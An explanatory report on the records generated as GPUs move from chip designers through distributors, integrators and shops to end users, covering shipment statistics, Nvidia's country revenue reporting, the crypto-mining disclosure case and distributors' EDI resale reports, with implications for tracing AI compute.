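# What sales records reveal about where GPUs end up

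## The route from chip maker to user

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many calculations at once. Companies first built GPUs to draw images for video games, and now also use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A GPU rarely goes straight from its designer to its user. It passes through board makers, wholesalers, computer builders, dealers and shops, and at each handover somebody records the sale in a document such as an order, invoice or delivery note. Together these records contain a good deal of information about where GPUs end up. They also have large gaps, because companies keep them to get paid and to ship the right goods, and a seller can do both without knowing where the chip will be in three years.

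Interest in where GPUs end up comes largely from AI policy. Proposals to oversee the training of very large AI models generally assume that an authority can find large stocks of chips. That is plausible for a big data centre whose owner buys directly from the chip maker, but less so when the same number of chips is spread across offices, laboratories and private homes. This is one reason some people have proposed a chip registry, an official list of chips, their owners and their locations. Data-centre chips can also become hard to trace. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a data-centre GPU from Nvidia) to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so the available evidence leaves much uncertain even about the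 most expensive chips.

### The companies in the chain

A chip company designs the GPU and pays other firms to make it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all design GPUs. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), which includes its yearly filing to the US securities regulator, lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and Samsung as producers of its silicon wafers, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembly, testing and packaging. Nvidia divides its buyers into direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers, who buy through a direct customer. Direct customers include board makers, distributors, server makers, system integrators, and some cloud companies and AI developers. An engineering office or a hospital is normally an indirect customer, so its name does not appear on Nvidia's invoice.

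Board partners such as Asus and MSI buy GPU chips and sell finished graphics cards under their own brands. A distributor is a wholesaler that buys from manufacturers and sells to resellers, builders and shops. TD Synnex, a large distributor, sells mainly to resellers, retailers, system integrators, service providers and end users, according to edgar.tools' *TD SYNNEX CORP*. A system integrator assembles PCs, workstations or servers from bought parts, while a server manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro designs and builds servers under its own name. Organisations often buy from a value-added reseller, a dealer that sells hardware with advice, installation or support. A retailer sells to the public, in shops or online. The end user is the person or organisation that will operate the hardware rather than resell or forward it.

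These roles overlap. TD Synnex, for instance, also offers systems design and integration, so one firm can hold both a wholesaler's and a builder's records for the same GPU.

The hardware falls roughly into consumer cards, workstation cards and servers. Consumer cards, which Nvidia sells as GeForce, go into gaming PCs. Workstation cards, its RTX PRO line, go into the desktop machines of designers and engineers. A small on-premises server holds several GPUs and sits in a building its owner controls. In the year to January 2026, gaming and professional visualisation together brought Nvidia about $19 billion of its $216 billion in revenue, or roughly 9%. The gaming figure also includes laptops and console chips. Nvidia does not report small servers separately, but includes them in its $194 billion of data centre revenue, along with the largest installations in the world.

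A GPU's product line is a weak guide to how buyers use it. All of Nvidia's RTX-class GPUs contain tensor cores, which are circuits for the arithmetic used in AI, and the company expects more PC owners to choose its GPUs for running AI programs at home. A sale recorded as "GeForce" could be for a gaming PC or for a rack of cards that trains AI models.

### A gaming card from a shop

The paper trail for a gaming card sold in a shop begins months before the sale, when a board partner sends the chip designer a purchase order with a part number, quantity, unit price, requested date and delivery address. The chip designer ships the chips with a delivery note listing the quantities, production lots and destination. It also sends an invoice with both companies' names and tax numbers, the amount due and the payment terms. At this stage, both companies count chips by the thousand, and the destination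 is a factory.

The board partner mounts each chip on a circuit board, adds memory and a cooler, and gives the finished card a serial number. Its production records may link that number to the chip. A distributor then orders, say, 2,000 cards. Much of the paperwork at this level is exchanged electronically. The *Vendor API Documentation* from Ingram Micro, a large distributor, describes how manufacturers can update the status of the company's purchase orders and send advance shipment notices with carrier and tracking details.

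The distributor sells 40 of the cards to a chain of shops. It sends the invoice to the chain's head office and the cards to a central warehouse. The chain then moves the cards to its branches and records this in internal transfer notes. The documents for these 40 cards therefore show different addresses, none of which is a user's.

A shop receipt shows the date, branch, product code, price and means of payment. It doesn't name a buyer who pays cash, whereas an online order records the buyer's name, e-mail address and delivery address. The shop may also store the graphics card's serial number, depending on its till system, but it needs only the product model's barcode to complete the sale. The last record is the warranty registration, which gives the board partner the buyer's name, e-mail address, purchase date and the card's serial number. This is often the only record that links a particular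 card to a particular person, but many buyers never register.

### Thirty workstations for an engineering firm

An engineering firm that needs 30 workstations usually starts by asking a value-added reseller for a quote. The quote gives the configuration, the price, an expiry date and the name of a contact at the firm. The firm answers with a purchase order that has its own reference number, a billing address and a delivery address. The reseller keeps little stock, so it places a matching order with a distributor or a system integrator. Distributors have automated their part of this process too. Ingram Micro's *API Overview* lists separate interfaces for catalogue searches, quotes, orders and invoices.

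The system integrator buys 30 workstation cards, installs one in each machine and creates a build record that links the machine's serial number to those of its main parts. Later paperwork tracks the machine rather than the card. The invoice may show only "workstation" and a configuration code, so a reader would need the integrator's parts list to learn that the machine contains a GPU and which one.

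The integrator often ships the machines directly to the firm, so the reseller invoices for hardware it never handled, and the integrator and the carrier hold the signed delivery note. The integrator opens a warranty entry with the firm's name, a contact, the 30 serial numbers and the date cover ends. This leaves a much better trail than the shop sale, because an organisation wants credit terms, tax invoices and somebody to call when a machine breaks. The most exact record is the firm's own asset register, which shows which room or employee has each machine, but no seller sees it.

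### One server with eight GPUs

Sales records for a server can begin before the hardware exists. *The challenges of sourcing GPUs as AI demand surges*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a market in which manufacturers divide scarce output among distributors, server makers and cloud providers, and distributors then choose among their own customers. Long-standing customers and buyers of complete systems tend to get priority. Distributors often ask for binding purchase orders, deposits and minimum volumes in return for a place in the queue.

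When a biotechnology company reserves an eight-GPU server in this way, the distributor or reseller records a quantity and a delivery date but no serial numbers, because the GPUs do not exist yet. An analyst who counted such orders as installed hardware would include machines that arrive late or never arrive.

Negotiating a discount can also create a record, because manufacturers commonly want to know who the customer is before they agree to a special price for a particular deal. Ingram Micro provides an interface through which manufacturers submit these prices, which it then extends to resellers and end users. The server manufacturer may therefore learn the biotechnology company's name before any hardware ships, separately from the resale reports that distributors send to manufacturers afterwards.

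When the GPUs arrive, the server manufacturer installs all eight and records their serial numbers under the server's number. Individual GPUs become much harder to trace once they travel inside complete systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The manufacturer's record of the serial numbers could solve this problem if the manufacturer keeps it and someone with a reason to trace the GPUs can access it.

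The reseller delivers the server, and its engineer may fill in an installation report with the site, room, date and a customer's signature. The support contract also includes a site address, since a repair engineer has to find the machine. These records are about as close as a seller ordinarily comes to recording where the server is used, and the address stays correct only if the customer reports every move. Sales contracts can go further. Pinsent Masons lists end-user restrictions and audit rights among the terms that buyers and distributors should settle. An audit right would let a seller check where the server is, but it provides no information unless the seller uses it.

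### Documents and fields

The table sets out what a typical sale leaves behind. Practice differs between companies, and few of them will hold every field.

| Handover | Documents | Typical fields | Usual holders | Does the end user appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to board partner or server manufacturer | Purchase order, delivery note, invoice | Part number, quantity, price, production lot, factory address | Both companies | Rarely |
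| Board partner to distributor | Purchase order, shipment notice, invoice | Card model, quantity, carton numbers, sometimes serial numbers, carrier, warehouse address | Both companies, carrier | No |
| Distributor to retailer, system integrator or reseller | Quote, order, delivery note, invoice | Dealer's account, product code, quantity, billing and shipping addresses | Both companies, carrier | Sometimes, for special prices and direct deliveries |
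| System integrator or server manufacturer to reseller or organisation | Build record, delivery note, warranty entry | Machine and part serial numbers, configuration, delivery site | Builder, carrier | Often |
| Value-added reseller to organisation | Quote, purchase order, invoice, installation report, support contract | Organisation, contact, configuration, billing address, site address | Reseller, customer | Usually |
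| Retailer to shopper | Receipt or online order, invoice | Date, product code, price, payment; online also name and address | Retailer, payment company | Online yes, at the counter often not |
| Shopper to board partner | Warranty registration | Name, e-mail address, serial number, purchase date | Board partner | Yes, if the shopper registers |

Records lower in the table more often include buyers' names, but they are spread across more companies. A chip designer has a few large accounts and can count everything it ships. Retailers and resellers know the buyers, but each sees only a small part of the market.

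In the trade, sell-in is the number of units a manufacturer ships into the sales channel, and sell-through is the number the channel sells to final buyers. Coverage is the share of all units for which a record names the current holder. It is the useful figure for judging how many units somebody could find today, which neither sell-in nor sell-through measures.

Sell-in, sell-through and coverage can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A board partner ships 1,000 cards into the channel, so sell-in is 1,000. Dealers sell 900 of them, so sell-through is 90%. Of those 900, shops sell 600 over the counter without taking a name, and resellers sell 300 to organisations on account. A year later, the dealers still have the 100 unsold cards, but 30 of the 300 sold on account have gone to second-hand buyers whom no record shows. The records then give the right holder for the 100 unsold cards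 and 270 of those sold on account, so coverage is 37%.

### Billing address, shipping address and place of use

Even a record with the right name can give the wrong location. Suppose the engineering firm has its headquarters in Munich, an accounts office in Kraków that pays all invoices, and a design office in Gothenburg that receives the 30 workstations. Half a year later, a project team takes ten of them to Oslo. The sellers' records list Kraków as the billing address and Gothenburg as the shipping address, but none of them show that a third of the machines are now in use in Norway.

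The same split can badly distort figures for whole countries. Nvidia attributed 22% of its sales from August to October 2024 to Singapore, at a time when people were asking whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained chips through the country. According to Fortune (2025), Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that 22% was the share Nvidia billed there, that international companies commonly centralise billing in such hubs, and that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The official text of his answer, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), adds that those deliveries went mainly to major enterprises and the government. Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to July 2024, which CapEdge reproduces, had already described shipments to Singapore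 as insignificant. The minister presented his figures as the result of checks "so far", and he did not establish where the other shipments went.

Since the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia has reported revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it has recalculated earlier years to match. On the new basis, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together made up 3.3% of revenue in the year to January 2025. Singapore alone had accounted for 22% of revenue in one quarter of that year under the old method, although the underlying deliveries were the same.

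Customers' headquarters are also a poor guide to where the hardware is. Nvidia's sales to customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to many server makers, came to $42 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Even an accurate delivery address does not establish where chips are used. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials compared the volume of chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, had imported with the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, and the two did not match. To test whether the chips were still there, the officials used information from outside the sales records. Authorities in both countries are examining whether restricted chips went on to China. Nvidia has said that it has found no evidence of diversion in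 the past.

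## Shipment, sales and inventory figures

Companies rarely let outsiders see their invoices, but many share totals with market researchers or investors. The totals don't name buyers, so nobody can use them to find a particular card, but they help an analyst estimate how many cards exist and how many are still unsold. The analyst needs both numbers to work out what share of the market is covered by a set of records that name buyers.

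### Who does the counting

Jon Peddie Research, a US market research firm, publishes widely quoted figures for graphics cards, which it calls add-in boards. According to its *Add-in Board report series*, the unit numbers come from GPU chip suppliers, and the firm also surveys board partners and PC manufacturers. It therefore counts shipments near the start of the supply chain. Subscribers pay $6,000 a year for four reports that divide shipments by chip supplier, region and market segment, while everyone else gets a press release with a headline total.

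That total covers very different users. A 2021 release from the firm, which TechPowerUp reprinted, lists desktop PCs, servers, rendering farms, mining farms and scientific instruments as machines that use add-in boards.

Mercury Research, another US firm, estimates suppliers' shares of the processor and graphics markets. A supplier's share depends on which products Mercury counts. According to Cnews.cz's *Intel zastavil rozjezd AMD, v jediném čtvrtletí získal 5 % trhu*, AMD had 30.1% of the market for PC and server processors in the third quarter of 2026, but 33.9% once Mercury added embedded chips and similar products, including the chips AMD makes for Sony and Microsoft game consoles.

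Retail panels, which are groups of shops that send their till data to a research company, count sales at the retail end of the supply chain. In *Become a retail partner*, Circana asks US shops for weekly sales and inventory reports and offers them monthly reports on trends, brand shares and best-selling models in return. Circana combines the data before release, so manufacturers and rival shops never see one retailer's numbers. GfK, a German company now owned by the research group NIQ, runs similar panels in many countries. In Japan, BCN collects daily till data from electronics chains and online shops and publishes rankings based on it.

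The London company CONTEXT collects sales data from a panel of distributors and shows its customers totals by product, country and type of reseller. The same card can appear in CONTEXT's data when a distributor sells it to a shop and in GfK's when the shop sells it to a gamer, so adding the two datasets would count it twice.

Some public bodies obtain finer detail than manufacturers do. The US Department of Agriculture's research service buys weekly sales data for each food product from Circana, by store or by store area (McLaughlin, slides for the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology). According to the US Census Bureau's *From check out to data product*, a retailer's till data can fill gaps when it has not answered an official survey. A government could presumably buy electronics data on similar terms. It might then learn that a shop in Ohio sold 60 graphics cards in one week. That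 would be a useful lead, but the government would still have to ask the shop who bought them.

| Source | Who supplies the data | Usual detail | What users of the data see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Peddie Research | GPU chip suppliers, with surveys of board partners and PC makers | Units by supplier, segment and region | Quarterly estimates |
| Mercury Research | Mainly chip suppliers | Units and shares by supplier and product type | Quarterly estimates |
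| Circana, GfK | Retailers | Sales by product, often weekly | Combined totals, brand shares, best-selling models |
| BCN | Japanese retailers | Daily sales by product | Rankings and brand shares |
| CONTEXT | Distributors | Sales by product and type of reseller | Combined totals by country |
| Chip makers' statements | The chip maker, partly from distributors' reports | Revenue, and a general description of channel inventory | Whatever the company tells investors |

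### Inventory links shipments to sales

One equation connects the counts at the two ends of the chain:

closing inventory = opening inventory + sell-in − sell-through

It holds if all the terms cover the same products and companies, and if sell-through leaves out cards that customers return. The table applies it to an invented product, with figures in thousands of cards.

| Quarter | Opening inventory | Sell-in | Sell-through | Closing inventory |
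|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 500 | 480 | 220 |
| Second | 220 | 550 | 430 | 340 |
| Third | 340 | 287 | 430 | 197 |

In the second quarter, sell-in rises by 10% while sales to users fall by about 10%, so dealers' stock grows from about six weeks of sales to more than ten. Someone who saw only the manufacturer's shipments would think the product was doing well. In the third quarter, dealers cut their orders to bring stock back to six weeks, and sell-in drops by almost half, although users buy exactly as many cards as before.

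This is harder with real data, because the change in inventory is a small difference between two large estimates. Suppose that users bought 11.4 million cards in a quarter. Channel inventory grew by 400,000 if sell-in was 11.8 million, but didn't grow at all if sell-in was 11.4 million. A 4% error in the shipment estimate is therefore enough to create or hide that growth, and the 2026 figures contain a discrepancy of about that size.

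### Testing the 2026 figures

Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* put shipments for the first quarter of 2026 at 11.82 million cards. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* put the second quarter at 12.5 million and reported a 10% rise, but the two totals differ by only about 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* gave the rise as 5.9%, consistent with those totals.

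Each new total and its published growth rate together give the earlier total that Jon Peddie Research must have used. The next table shows this calculation for four quarters, in millions of cards. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026).

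| Quarter | Total | Published change | Previous quarter, implied | Previous quarter, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 11.48 | −4.4% | 12.01 | 12.02 |
| Q1 2026 | 11.82 | −0.6% | 11.89 | 11.48 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | +10.0% | 11.36 | 11.82 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.22 | −9.9% | 12.45 | 12.5 |

The first and last rows agree to within rounding. In the second row, the previous quarter's figure has risen by about 410,000 cards, and in the third it has fallen by about 460,000. A 10% rise in the second quarter makes sense if the firm had cut its first-quarter estimate to about 11.4 million.

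The attach rate, the number of cards shipped for every 100 desktop processors, supports this. Peddie gave 89% for the second quarter and called it a rise of 23%, which implies about 72% for the first quarter. The first-quarter rate published three months earlier was 76%. The release also said desktop processors fell 10.5% to 14 million, which fits the first-quarter processor figure already published. So between the two releases, the first-quarter processor count stayed the same and the card count fell, again to about 11.4 million.

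The firm's wider count of all PC GPUs, which includes those built into processors and laptops, shows the same pattern. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* gives a first-quarter total of 70.3 million. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* gives 75.5 million for the next quarter, up 10.4%, which implies a first-quarter total of 68.4 million. Nvidia's first-quarter share was 25% in Cnews.cz's *Tržní podíly výrobců GPU v Q1 2026* (2026), but 23% in the comparison that Cnews.cz's *Tržní podíly GPU* printed a quarter later. Applying each share to its matching total makes Nvidia's first-quarter shipments roughly 1.8 million lower in the later figures, which accounts for nearly the whole difference between the two totals.

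Jon Peddie Research's annual total also supports the upward revision to the last quarter of 2025. The firm now gives 44.8 million cards for the whole year. The quarterly figures as first published add up to 44.3 million: 9.2 million, in I-Connect007's *PC AIB Shipments Follow Seasonality, Show Nominal Increase for Q4’24* (2025); 11.6 million, in Peddie's *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter* (2025); 12.02 million, in Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025); and 11.48 million. Using the implied 11.89 million for the last quarter, and the slightly higher second-quarter figure implied by the next release, brings the sum to 44.8 million.

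Most of the cards added to that quarter's total seem to be AMD's. When the figures first came out, PC Gamer's *Gamers are buying fewer graphics cards according to a new research report* put AMD's share of shipments at 5% and Nvidia's at about 94%. The later comparison in Cnews.cz put AMD at 8% and Nvidia at 91%. That change would raise AMD's shipments from around 570,000 cards to around 950,000 and leave Nvidia's almost unchanged.

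Revision is therefore by far the most likely explanation for the gap, although the press releases don't announce any. Cnews.cz has also noticed that the firm sometimes revises its figures and sometimes makes mistakes. The releases contain some obvious errors. The first-quarter release gives annual growth as both 28.3% and 8.3%, and only 28.3% fits the 9.2 million cards of a year earlier. The release for the third quarter of 2025 gives an attach rate of 162%, but its own totals give 63%. Anyone using these series should take the newest value for each quarter and allow for an error of perhaps 4%, or more for a small supplier such as AMD.

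Where the second quarter's 12.5 million cards went is less clear. This was the highest quarterly total since early 2022, yet desktop processor shipments were falling. Tom's Hardware concluded that most of the cards were aimed at gamers buying in shops. Cnews.cz thought many had probably gone into older PCs as upgrades, or into workstations and servers for AI, where one machine can hold several cards. In an earlier period, card sales also began to rise while PC sales fell once cryptocurrency mining became widespread in 2015, according to a Jon Peddie Research release that TechPowerUp reprinted.

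The third-quarter figures also point to timing and stock. Cards fell to 11.2 million while desktop processors rose to 17.4 million, so the attach rate dropped from 89% to about 64%, too large a change in three months to come from how people build PCs. Jon Peddie Research blamed high prices, purchases made early to beat price rises, and PC makers that had rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter and then kept them low. Some of the 12.5 million cards were therefore probably still in PC makers' warehouses at the end of June, though the public figures don't show how many.

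Estimates of how many cards are in use are even less reliable, though this number matters more than quarterly shipments to anyone trying to find dispersed computing power. In December 2025, Peddie expected an installed base of 152 million cards at the end of 2029. In its release for the first quarter of 2026, the firm raised this forecast by 31 million, to 183 million, even though it also forecast a faster decline in shipments. It must have changed something else in its model, perhaps its estimate of today's installed base or of how long people keep their cards.

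### Did Nvidia know that miners were buying gaming cards?

Cryptocurrency mining was the main test of how much a chip maker knows about its buyers. Miners run calculations that verify transactions and receive coins in return. In 2017, many of them bought GeForce gaming cards to mine Ethereum and other currencies. Nvidia also sold processors specifically for mining and reported that revenue outside its gaming business. But it mostly invoiced board partners and distributors for gaming cards, and a card's product code was the same whether it went to a miner or a gamer.

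In May 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Nvidia over two quarterly reports from the company's 2018 fiscal year. The SEC's order found that cryptocurrency mining had driven a significant part of the growth in gaming revenue, and that Nvidia had information about this but did not disclose it. Sales staff, especially in China, had told the company that they believed miners were increasing demand. Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The order is good evidence that Nvidia knew in broad terms that mining was raising its gaming sales, but it doesn't establish that Nvidia could name the miners or count their cards.

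In a suit that began in 2018, Nvidia shareholders, with the Swedish fund manager E. Ohman J:or Fonder as a lead plaintiff, accused the company of hiding how much it depended on cryptocurrency miners. Their consultants, Prysm Group, calculated how many GPUs would provide the mining networks' total computing power and assigned Nvidia a share of them. They estimated that Nvidia's mining revenue was $1.73 billion between May 2017 and July 2018, about $1.13 billion more than the company had attributed to mining. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets separately estimated $1.95 billion over a similar period, or $1.35 billion more than Nvidia's figure.

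Neither came from Nvidia's sales records. The complaint's evidence from inside the company came from former employees, who described a central sales database and data from GeForce Experience, a program that owners of gaming cards install on their PCs. According to the complaint, this program helped Nvidia see how people were using its GPUs. Nvidia objected that the shareholders could not show what any internal document contained about sales to miners, and that an outside expert's assumptions could not replace that evidence.

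A trial court dismissed the suit in 2021. In August 2023, two of three appeal judges revived the claims against Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but upheld the dismissal of the claims against the finance chief, Colette Kress. The Supreme Court heard Nvidia's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it a month later without deciding the legal question. The appeal ruling stood, and the case went back to the trial court in California. These rulings concerned whether the allegations were detailed enough for the suit to continue, so they do not settle which revenue estimate was right.

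If the allegations about GeForce Experience are correct, Nvidia's best evidence of mining came from software on users' machines and from sales staff's conversations with customers. A chip maker could learn from such evidence that a third of its cards in some country were going to miners without having a list of those miners.

The end of the boom also illustrates the inventory equation. Mining demand collapsed in 2018, and in November Nvidia forecast lower revenue and blamed excess channel inventory. Dealers had to clear unsold cards while some miners were putting used ones up for sale. By the second half of 2019, Nvidia was describing its channel inventory as healthy, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Jon Peddie Research*, and the industry's card shipments rose by 42.2% in one quarter. Shipments were only 6.2% higher than a year earlier, so part of the jump probably came from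 seasonal demand and from dealers returning to normal orders.

### Nvidia's revenue by country

Investors also use Nvidia's revenue by country to judge where its chips go. In November 2025, Nvidia began assigning revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. Its original report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18% of revenue to Singapore and another 6% to other countries outside the United States, Taiwan and China. After the recalculation, Singapore and those other countries accounted for only 3.3% combined, because Nvidia had reassigned about $27 billion of sales to the United States, Taiwan and China.

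According to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*, the new method attributed another $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers headquartered in China. Nvidia had originally reported $17.1 billion for China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025. If both figures refer to that year, the new method raised the Chinese total by nearly half.

The new figures are better for judging how much Nvidia depends on Chinese companies, but Nvidia warns that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places. IBTimes UK described one such case involving Aivres Systems, a California server company that is an indirect subsidiary of the Chinese company IEIT Systems. Trade records show that Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February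 2026. The reported recipients included two Malaysian companies that provide cloud AI services to Alibaba and ByteDance. Nvidia could reasonably book such a sale under the United States, where Aivres is based, or under China, where its parent is. The computers went to Southeast Asia in either case, and the trade records don't show that any restricted chips went on to China.

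## Distributors' resale reports to manufacturers

A manufacturer that sells graphics cards to a distributor learns where they go next from the distributor's resale report, a periodic statement of what the distributor sold, to whom and where. The industry calls this a point-of-sale report, although the sale is usually to a shop or reseller, and the cards may be resold once or twice more before they reach the final buyer. Resale reports list individual sales, so they are far more detailed than the totals that research firms compile from distributors' data.

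### Payments that need proof of sale

Distributors send these reports largely because payments from manufacturers depend on them. Manufacturers pay distributors and resellers in several ways after the original purchase, and each kind of payment requires its own evidence.

Price protection compensates a distributor when a manufacturer lowers its prices. If a board partner cuts a card from $600 to $550 while a distributor has 400 in stock, the distributor can claim 400 × $50, or $20,000. The board partner has to know how many cards were unsold on the day of the cut, but it doesn't need any customer's name.

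To claim a special price, a distributor has to name the end customer in its resale report. Suppose a distributor has bought workstation cards at $2,000 each, and a reseller needs a lower price to win an order for 30 of them from an engineering firm. The manufacturer agrees to reduce the distributor's cost to $1,700 for this firm only. The distributor ships the cards from stock at a lower price, then claims back $300 on each from the manufacturer, or $9,000 in total. This arrangement is called ship and debit. The manufacturer can check the claim only if the report names the firm and gives the number of the special-price agreement.

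Resellers face similar demands. Under Ingram Micro's *Products and Services General Terms and Conditions* (2026), a manufacturer offering a special price may require the reseller to sell only to named customers, disclose customer information so the manufacturer can verify the end user, and provide copies of invoices, purchase orders or shipping documents. A reseller that breaks the conditions may have to repay the whole discount. Ingram Micro's *Sales Terms and Conditions* (2020) for exports to Latin America also make discounts depend on the goods going to an authorised country, and let Ingram Micro inspect the buyer's records with ten days' notice.

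These checks matter because a reseller could ask for a discount in the name of an eligible customer and then sell the cards to somebody else at a profit. Manufacturers therefore have the most reason to check special-price sales, which are also the sales where a reseller has the most reason to give a false name.

Sales bonuses depend instead on who made the sale. In December 2022, the board partner PNY offered US resellers a $10 gift card for every ten qualifying products they sold, up to $500 per salesperson (PNY, 2022). The scheme covered ten part numbers for workstation cards and four for GeForce cards, and PNY calculated the bonuses from distributors' resale reports. Nvidia (2016) ran a scheme for distributors' own sales staff and counted only products from authorised board partners. It checked disputed payments against the distributors' sales data and warned that late data would delay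 payment. Nvidia could therefore learn about distributors' sales of cards that it had not sold to them directly.

In deal registration, a reseller tells a manufacturer about a sale it is still working on and usually names the prospective customer. In return, the reseller may get a better price or some protection against rival resellers. The distributor Dicker Data advertises exclusive prices on Nvidia orders through deal registration. CRN's *Nvidia Expands Partner Program With New Incentives, Training* describes a portal where Nvidia's partners can see their registered deals alongside past revenue and rebates. A registration can give the manufacturer a customer's name early, but the customer may never buy.

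| Payment or benefit | What the manufacturer has to check | Name it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Volume rebate | Units bought or sold in a period | Distributor or reseller |
| Price protection | Unsold units on the day of a price cut | Distributor |
| Special price | Units sold under an approved agreement | End customer |
| Sales bonus | Units sold by a participating seller | Reseller or salesperson |
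| Deal registration | Which reseller is pursuing a project | Prospective end customer |

### The electronic messages

Large companies exchange much of this information by electronic data interchange (EDI), in which their computers send each other messages in an agreed format. In North America, the standards body X12 maintains the formats, including message 867 for resale. According to X12's *Product Transfer and Resale Report*, a company can use this message to report stock moved between locations, or sales to end customers with or without lost orders. Manufacturers publish guides to the parts of the message they want partners to use, such as the chip maker Texas Instruments' *Product Transfer and Resale Report (867)*.

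Stedi's *X12 867 Product Transfer and Resale Report* describes a version of the report for distributors. The file opens with a reference number and a date. The manufacturer uses the number to avoid processing the same report twice. The date falls within the month that the report covers, so a file of July sales sent on 4 August carries a July date. The distributor then identifies itself and the branch that made the sales.

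Each sale follows as a separate entry. The distributor marks it as an ordinary sale from stock or a ship-and-debit sale, identifies the end customer, and gives the customer's city, state and postcode. It adds the manufacturer's part number, the quantity, the unit price and its own invoice number. A ship-and-debit sale also needs the agreement number. The distributor can identify the customer by an account number, which is of little use to a manufacturer without the table that links account numbers to names.

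CDW's *867 Product Transfer and Resale Report* (2018) describes the version of the report that CDW, a large US reseller, sends. This version has fields for the names and addresses of the payer and the recipient of the goods, but no separate field for the place of use. It also has a field for serial numbers, which Stedi's version lacks. The only sale type it lists is ship and debit, so CDW may have designed the report mainly for special-price claims.

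| Field | Stedi's version | CDW's version | Compulsory in the X12 format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of sale | Stock, or ship and debit | Ship and debit | Yes |
| Customer | End user, by code | Billing and shipping parties, by name | No |
| City and postcode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Part number and quantity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unit price | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement or deal number | For ship-and-debit sales | Yes | No |
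| Serial number | No | Yes | No |

As the last column shows, the format requires little more than a date and a type of sale, apart from the lines that open and close the message. A file could omit the customer, the product and the quantity and still be valid. CDW's guide marks all three as used, so CDW's files should contain them. But to be sure of getting the fields it wants, a manufacturer has to require them in its contract or refuse to pay incomplete claims.

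Message 852 typically lists the quantity of each product on hand, on order and sold at each location during a period, without naming customers. A manufacturer can use it to calculate channel inventory and check price-protection claims. Retailers also use it to report sales by shop.

### Reporting duties in contracts

US companies sometimes have to publish important contracts with their securities filings. One such contract, Ingram Micro and Websense's *Distribution Agreement*, gave Websense, a maker of web-filtering software, access to standard monthly sales reports and weekly stock reports. Websense might have to sign a separate licence and pay a fee for other sales data. Ingram Micro's earlier 1998 contract with the software company Red Hat, reproduced in FindLaw's *Distribution Agreement* (2015), also included standard reports and required a separate licence for any further sales information.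 Neither reporting clause lists the fields in a standard report, so the contracts don't establish that manufacturers routinely received customers' names.

Websense got those names from Ingram Micro's purchase orders instead. Each order had to name the reseller and the end-user company and give a contact's name and e-mail address. For orders of 5,000 seats or more, the end user also had to sign a form. Websense sold subscriptions that it activated with a key, so its orders were tied to particular customers. A distributor usually buys graphics cards for stock before it knows who will want them, and a card works without activation. The Websense contract is therefore good evidence of how often distributors report, but poor evidence of how often hardware makers learn who the user is.

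Under the terms of the Nvidia Partner Network, Nvidia's programme for resellers and other sellers, members let Nvidia request their monthly sales data for Nvidia products from their distributors. This gives Nvidia a way to learn what a reseller bought even if the reseller sends no report. The clause doesn't specify whether the data must name the reseller's customers.

Smaller sellers may not have to report their sales. *Partner Qualifying Criteria Benefits* (2025), from NetAlly, a maker of network-testing equipment, requires monthly sales and stock reports from three of its five categories of partner but offers deal registration to all five. For the other two categories, a registered deal may be the manufacturer's only record of a customer's name.

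### An invented report, line by line

The table shows part of an invented July report from a US distributor to a board partner. The distributor has entered every customer in the end-user field.

| Line | Date | Product | Quantity | Customer as entered | Location | Type of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 July | Workstation card | 30 | Harbor Structural Engineers | Toledo, 43604 | Ship and debit, agreement 1182 |
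| 2 | 8 July | Gaming card | 400 | A retail chain | Columbus, 43217 | Stock |
| 3 | 11 July | Gaming card | 24 | Lakeside PCs | Dayton, 45402 | Stock |
| 4 | 15 July | Workstation card | 12 | Account 20817 | Blank | Stock |
| 5 | 22 July | Gaming card | −35 | A retail chain | Columbus, 43217 | Return |
| 6 | 29 July | Gaming card | 150 | A second distributor | Miami, 33122 | Stock |

Line 1 names a real end user because the discount depended on it. The board partner can compare the entry with agreement 1182 and ask for the reseller's invoice. Even so, Toledo may be the firm's head office, and the cards may be in use somewhere else.

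Line 2 gives the address of the retail chain's central warehouse. The chain may later report its shops' sales, but probably as totals. Sears' *867 Product Transfer and Resale Report* (2006) had a code for summary entries and others for individual kinds of sale, so the same message can carry either.
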